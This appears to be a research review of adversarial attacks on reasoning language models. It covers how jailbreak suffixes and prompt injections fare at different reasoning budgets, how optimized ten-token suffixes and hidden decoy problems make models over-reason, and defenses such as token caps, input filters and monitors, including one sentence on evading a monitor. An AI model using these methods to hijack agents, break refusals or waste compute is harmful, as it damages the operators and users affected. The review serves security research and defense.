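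The two failures may also differ in kind. A vision model that names the wrong object has misidentified its input. Some research on refusal directions suggests that a chatbot attacked with a suffix may still represent the request as harmful and answer anyway, so a better understanding of the input wouldn't necessarily fix the problem. Researchers can also measure exactly how far an altered image is from the original, but there is no equally natural measure for gibberish text.

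### The closest tests of a fixed attack

The most recent evidence on a fixed attack is from prompt injection. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write injections against GPT-5.6-Terra set to its middle reasoning effort, then froze the attacking model and tested it at other settings. A single attempt succeeded 19.4% of the time at low effort, 18.3% at the middle setting and 17.6% at high effort. More reasoning helped very little, although the attacking model had trained only against the middle setting. These injections are readable text, however, and an effort setting doesn't specify how many tokens the model will use.

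Chen and colleagues found that setting gpt-oss's reasoning effort to low, medium or high made little difference to three of their jailbreaks. The comparison apparently didn't include their optimized suffixes.

Tests that only compare reasoning with no reasoning have had conflicting results. In *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026), turning reasoning on made Qwen-Flash easier to hijack in seven of eight comparisons. In banking tasks, one attack's success rate rose from 33% to 66%. The paper suggests that reasoning made the model better at carrying out the injected task but not at detecting the attack. By contrast, *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) used a readable multi-turn jailbreak and found a success rate of 97% on Kimi K2 but 42% on Kimi K2 Thinking. These are separate versions of the model, so their training may account for some of the gap.

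Yang's comparison of Qwen3 models is the closest GCG test of whether longer reasoning weakens a suffix, and the attack succeeded more often with reasoning on. But it tested only reasoning on and off, so the success rate could still rise when reasoning begins and then fall as the trace gets longer.

Yang also found that harmful answers tended to follow longer traces. But a model may need more text to plan a detailed answer than to decide to refuse, so this doesn't show that length causes harm. Similarly, Zaremba and colleagues found that at every reasoning level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in typical cases, even though raising the level generally made the model safer. A difficult or confusing input could both lengthen the trace and make the attack more likely to work.

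Comparisons between models can mislead in the same way. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested prompt injection on 19 models working as agents. Models that took longer over ordinary tasks were easier to hijack, with a correlation of about 0.50, but within each model the correlation was about zero.

The content of a model's reasoning may matter more than its length. Yang added text that made the reasoning trace begin with a commitment to check whether the request was safe. GCG's success rate on HarmBench requests fell from 26.0% to 0.6% on Qwen3-8B and from 51.0% to 6.0% on a distilled R1 model. The share of Qwen3 traces with explicit safety checks rose from almost none to 69%. But the added text also came between the suffix and the reply, which could have disrupted the attack regardless of the text's content. Yang doesn't report a new suffix search against the modified prompts,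 so an attacker who knew about the added text might do better.

### An experiment that would answer the question

A direct test would use one model's weights, several reasoning budgets and a separate suffix search at each budget. Researchers would then try every set of suffixes at every budget. These invented success rates show why both steps matter:

| Budget during the search | Tested at 100 tokens | Tested at 1,000 tokens | Tested at 8,000 tokens |
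|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| 1,000 tokens | 35% | 38% | 20% |
| 8,000 tokens | 30% | 34% | 36% |

Longer reasoning seems to cut the success rate from 40% to 10% when the attacker reuses suffixes from the 100-token search. But an attacker who repeats the search at each reasoning budget succeeds 40%, 38% and 36% of the time. In this example, longer reasoning protects the model only from suffixes made for shorter traces. If the success rate also fell to 10% after a new search, that would be much better evidence that the extra reasoning helps, provided the search at 8,000 tokens was strong enough.

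It is hard to compare attacks fairly across reasoning budgets, because a search through the trace takes more computation as the budget grows. Researchers would need to report results both for an equal number of search steps and for equal computing time. Keeping the steps equal gives the attacker more computation at longer budgets, while keeping the time equal allows fewer steps, in which case a lower success rate might only reflect a weaker search.

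Forcing a budget can also change the model's behavior without any attack. Cutting a trace short may make the model answer before it has reached a decision, and prompting it to continue may lead it to reconsider a refusal. Testing plain requests and random suffixes at every budget would reveal these effects. Researchers should also record how long the model actually reasoned, because a suffix can lengthen the trace, as *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* shows, or shorten it. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less and become easier to attack, though o1-preview mostly resisted it.

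The attack must also work fairly often at the shortest reasoning budget, or a decline at longer budgets will be hard to detect. In Yang's tests with reasoning on, GCG succeeded on only 9.2% of AdvBench requests to Qwen3-8B. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a drop from 10% to 5%, a study would need more than 400 requests at each budget if each budget used different requests. Using the same requests at every budget could reduce that number, and so could a stronger attack such as IRIS.

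## Suffixes that make a model reason for too long

GCG can also search for a suffix that makes a model waste computation on a harmless question. These attacks don't have to overcome a refusal, so they test more directly whether optimized tokens can influence a reasoning model at all. The tokens can do so at least when the attacker has the model's weights. Ten-token suffixes made two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 reason for about three to nine times as long. Some of the effect seems to carry over to o3-mini, on which plain GCG's refusal-breaking suffixes failed completely.

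### Optimizing for length

In *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs*, the target is a long piece of reasoning instead of a short opening. The team first refined an instruction that makes the model write at length and saved what it wrote, up to 3,000 tokens per question. The search then looked for ten tokens that would have a similar effect without the instruction. Its loss has three parts:

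- The first makes the saved text more likely, but counts only the 1% of its tokens that depend most on the prompt. The model can predict most of the others from the preceding text, whatever the suffix.
- The second favors words that often start a new line of reasoning, such as "wait" and "alternatively". A program picks them by counting how sentences in the saved text begin.
- The third makes the end-of-thinking marker, and the token that ends the whole response, less likely at every position.

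The search computes all three along the saved text, so it doesn't need to generate a new trace. This shortcut is risky for a jailbreak, because the model may write a different trace that leads to a refusal, but it is much less risky here because almost any long trace will do.

Each part of the loss helped lengthen the reasoning traces. On the Llama-based model, the first part alone raised the average trace length from 574 tokens to 1,100, and all three together raised it to 1,914. When the first part covered every token in the saved text instead of only the most prompt-dependent ones, the average was only 660.

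### Effect on the two distilled models

The team ran a separate 1,000-step search for each of 50 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and 50 from ORCA, another math collection. They compared the resulting suffixes with suffixes of ten random tokens and with an irrelevant remark about how much cats sleep, taken from an earlier attack called CatAttack. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens when the model always picks its most likely next token.

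| Model and questions | No suffix | Random suffix | Cat sentence | Optimized suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GSM8K | 574 | 496 | 668 | 1,914 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, ORCA | 344 | 338 | 499 | 1,575 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GSM8K | 169 | 167 | 237 | 1,531 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, ORCA | 379 | 532 | 531 | 1,459 |

The optimized suffixes had a much larger effect than random tokens in all four cases, so the search matters. Random tokens had a noticeable effect in only one case. The results were similar when the model sampled its output tokens at random, as chatbots normally do.

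The ninefold increase is for the Qwen-based model on GSM8K, where it normally reasons very little. The cost of a response rose less than ninefold because the model also has to write an answer, and the answers became shorter.

| Model and questions | Total tokens | Delay (seconds) | Energy (joules) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GSM8K | 839 → 2,074 | 22.2 → 54.9 | 4,712 → 12,827 | 70% → 92% |
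| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, ORCA | 603 → 1,743 | 14.7 → 47.2 | 2,789 → 9,929 | 82% → 80% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GSM8K | 479 → 1,724 | 11.9 → 42.4 | 2,535 → 8,188 | 82% → 88% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, ORCA | 626 → 1,624 | 15.6 → 39.6 | 2,910 → 9,155 | 86% → 88% |

Delay and energy rose by a factor of about 2.5 to 3.6. Accuracy never fell by more than two percentage points, and the Llama-based model's accuracy on GSM8K rose by 22 points. Some of its extra reasoning therefore helped, which fits the evidence that longer reasoning improves performance on tasks with clear-cut answers. Because accuracy fell so little, if at all, a user who checks only the answers would see nothing wrong.

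The attack is an inefficient way to exhaust someone's computers. If each step tested 64 candidates on a saved text of about 1,250 tokens, the attacker had to process some 80 million tokens to make the model write about 1,300 extra ones. Processing a token takes less compute than generating one, but not nearly enough to offset that gap. The attack would waste more compute than it uses only if one suffix could be reused many times, and the team didn't test their suffixes on other questions.

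### The sentence about cats

CatAttack uses irrelevant text to cause wrong answers, without any gradient-based search. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite 1,618 math problems that DeepSeek-V3 could solve, with up to 20 attempts at each to make V3 answer incorrectly. This worked on 574 problems, and 114 of the rewritten versions also produced wrong answers from R1. The team checked these by hand and found that only about 60% kept the original problem's meaning.

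From the valid ones, they took three additions that could go after any problem: general advice about saving money, the cat sentence, and a question suggesting a wrong answer. On 225 new problems, R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%. But the 4.5% includes every problem where any of the three additions led to an error, which gives the attack more chances. Individually, the additions multiplied R1's error rate by 1.7, 1.0 and 2.0. If the paper lists them in the same order throughout, the cat sentence had no effect on R1's accuracy, although the paper claims it more than doubles the chance of an error.

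The additions also made some responses longer. The table shows how often a response exceeded a given multiple of its original length.

| Response length | o1 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1.5 times the original | 26.4% | 16.8% | 28.0% | 42.2% |
| Over 2 times | 9.9% | 6.0% | 16.2% | 32.5% |
| Over 4 times | 1.3% | 3.0% | 4.8% | 15.3% |

Rajeev and colleagues don't report how often a second response to the unchanged problem would pass the same thresholds. Reasoning models' responses vary a good deal in length from run to run, so chance may account for many of these cases.

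### Transfer to larger models

Excessive Reasoning Attack also tested its GSM8K suffixes, unchanged, on four larger models. The table shows the average total output and how it changed.

| Target | No suffix | Suffixes from the Llama-based model | Suffixes from the Qwen-based model |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 456 | +297 | +647 |
| o3-mini | 385 | +245 | +596 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,269 | −87 | +260 |
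| QwQ-32B | 2,149 | −157 | +657 |

Suffixes from the Qwen-based model made all four targets write more, and o3-mini's output grew to about two and a half times its usual length. Suffixes from the Llama-based model lengthened the output of the two OpenAI models but slightly shortened that of R1 and QwQ. Accuracy changed by at most four percentage points.

The paper suggests that suffixes transfer better between models with the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and says that R1 and QwQ share Qwen's. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama-based suffixes worked on OpenAI's models, which use neither Llama's tokenizer nor Qwen's. The Qwen-based suffixes also did better on every target, so they may have been stronger overall. It's also doubtful that the full R1 uses Qwen's tokenizer, because it shares a base model with DeepSeek-V3, and only some of its distilled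 versions are built on Qwen.

The lack of random suffixes in the transfer test is a bigger gap. A model may write more just because it tries to interpret the gibberish, as the Qwen-based model apparently did on ORCA. Both sets of suffixes are gibberish of the same length, so the difference in their effects is some evidence that their content matters. But it doesn't show how much of the increase comes from the search.

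None of the studies reviewed here independently replicates the transfer result, and the nearest test was negative. *ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Engorgio, an older method that optimizes gibberish prompts to make a model less likely to end its reply. Across ten models, replies to these prompts averaged 282 to 731 tokens, depending on the version, compared with 1,158 for simple factual questions. But Engorgio's loss doesn't include the end-of-thinking marker, so this result may be a poor guide to suffixes that target the reasoning trace.

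### Why these suffixes might transfer better

This result contrasts sharply with o3-mini's resistance to Huang and colleagues' plain GCG suffixes, but the two experiments measure success differently. A jailbreak counts only if it gets past the refusal, so a suffix that merely weakens the refusal scores zero. Length has no such threshold, so even a weak effect changes the average.

The length suffixes also worked well on their source models, whereas plain GCG had almost never worked on Llama-3, the source of the refusal-breaking suffixes. The length suffixes' source models were themselves reasoning models, so the search could target tendencies that other reasoning models share.

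Safety training probably matters too, since a jailbreak has to overcome it in both the source and target models. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* finds that the suffix property that best predicts transfer is how far the suffix shifts a model's activations away from the refusal direction. A suffix on a math question doesn't need to cause this shift, and a filter for harmful content is unlikely to block the question.

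Reasoning models may already tend to reason for too long, which is what the attacker wants. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they can write long, repetitive traces for problems as simple as 2 + 3. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) describes overthinking as a systemic bias of these models, which would explain why an input that triggers it in one model often triggers it in another. A fair comparison would make both kinds of suffix on the same source model, test them on the same targets, and include random suffixes for each.

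### Readable decoy problems

Readable text slows models down far more than gibberish does, and it was also better at breaking refusals. In *OVERTHINK*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) hid decoy problems, such as long step-by-step probability calculations, in documents that a model reads while answering a question. On one set of factual questions, o1's reasoning grew from about 160 tokens to 7,440 with no loss of accuracy. Decoys tuned on o1 worked at least as well on R1 as those tuned on R1.

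### Budget caps

*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) notes that the most direct defense is to limit how many tokens a model may use on a request. A cap works regardless of how the attack prolongs reasoning, and it limits the damage from any one request. Liu and colleagues simulated a server that handles one request at a time, where 10% of the requests were readable puzzles designed to prolong reasoning.

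| Cap on response length | Drop in ordinary requests served | Attackers' share of computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 28.5% | 27.4% |
| 8,000 tokens | 34.1% | 43.0% |
| 16,000 tokens | 44.7% | 57.2% |
| 32,000 tokens | 49.8% | 64.3% |

Some of the drop would occur without an attack, because the malicious requests replaced a tenth of the ordinary ones. Even so, the lowest cap prevented much of the harm. But hard, legitimate questions also need long answers. In the same study, the ten models averaged about 11,900 tokens per problem on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 18,100. Liu and colleagues report that providers often set caps of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens for this reason.

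Caps that high would not stop the ten-token suffixes, whose traces averaged fewer than 2,000 tokens. The attack makes a model use as many tokens on an easy question as on a moderately hard one, so a uniform cap can't limit one without limiting the other. Lowering a model's reasoning effort has a similar limitation. When Kumar and colleagues set o1 to low effort, their attack produced about half as many reasoning tokens as at high effort, but still 14 times as many as o1 normally used at the low setting.

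Caps would do less harm if a model could stop as soon as more reasoning no longer helped. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) cut reasoning traces off at many points and had the model answer from each one. Across six models, 64.3% of reasoning tokens came after accuracy had first peaked, and accuracy at the end of the trace was nine percentage points below that peak. The peak is the best of many noisy measurements, so the true loss is probably smaller.

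Models also use some unnecessary tokens on hard questions. With Qwen3-4B-Thinking, *ThinkBrake* (2025) found that stopping at the ideal moment would have saved 44% of the tokens on AIME problems and corrected 61% of the wrong answers. But both studies found the best stopping point in hindsight, by checking answers against the correct solution. In Guan and colleagues' data, the share of unnecessary tokens also differed by an average of 20 percentage points between two traces for the same question, so even a token cap chosen for a single question would often be too high or too low.

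A system could instead set the budget from the user's question before the model reads any outside text, as Kumar and colleagues suggest. That might help against decoys in documents, but not against a suffix in the question itself. Gibberish suffixes may be easier to stop by filtering the input. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a filter that combined a test for improbable text with GPT-4o's judgment caught every Engorgio prompt without flagging any ordinary questions. The team didn't test a normal question followed by ten gibberish tokens, which would give the filter less to detect.

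Another option is to monitor the model as it reasons. In *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that fixed budgets can discard useful work. They trained a classifier to recognize from a model's attention whether the model is reflecting usefully, reflecting too much or repeating itself. The classifier scored about 90% on a standard accuracy measure. Adjusting the attention when it detected a problem cut the share of responses stuck in loops by 9.8 percentage points across five models. An attacker with the model's weights could include such a classifier in the search for suffixes, to find ones that prolong reasoning but that the classifier doesn't flag.
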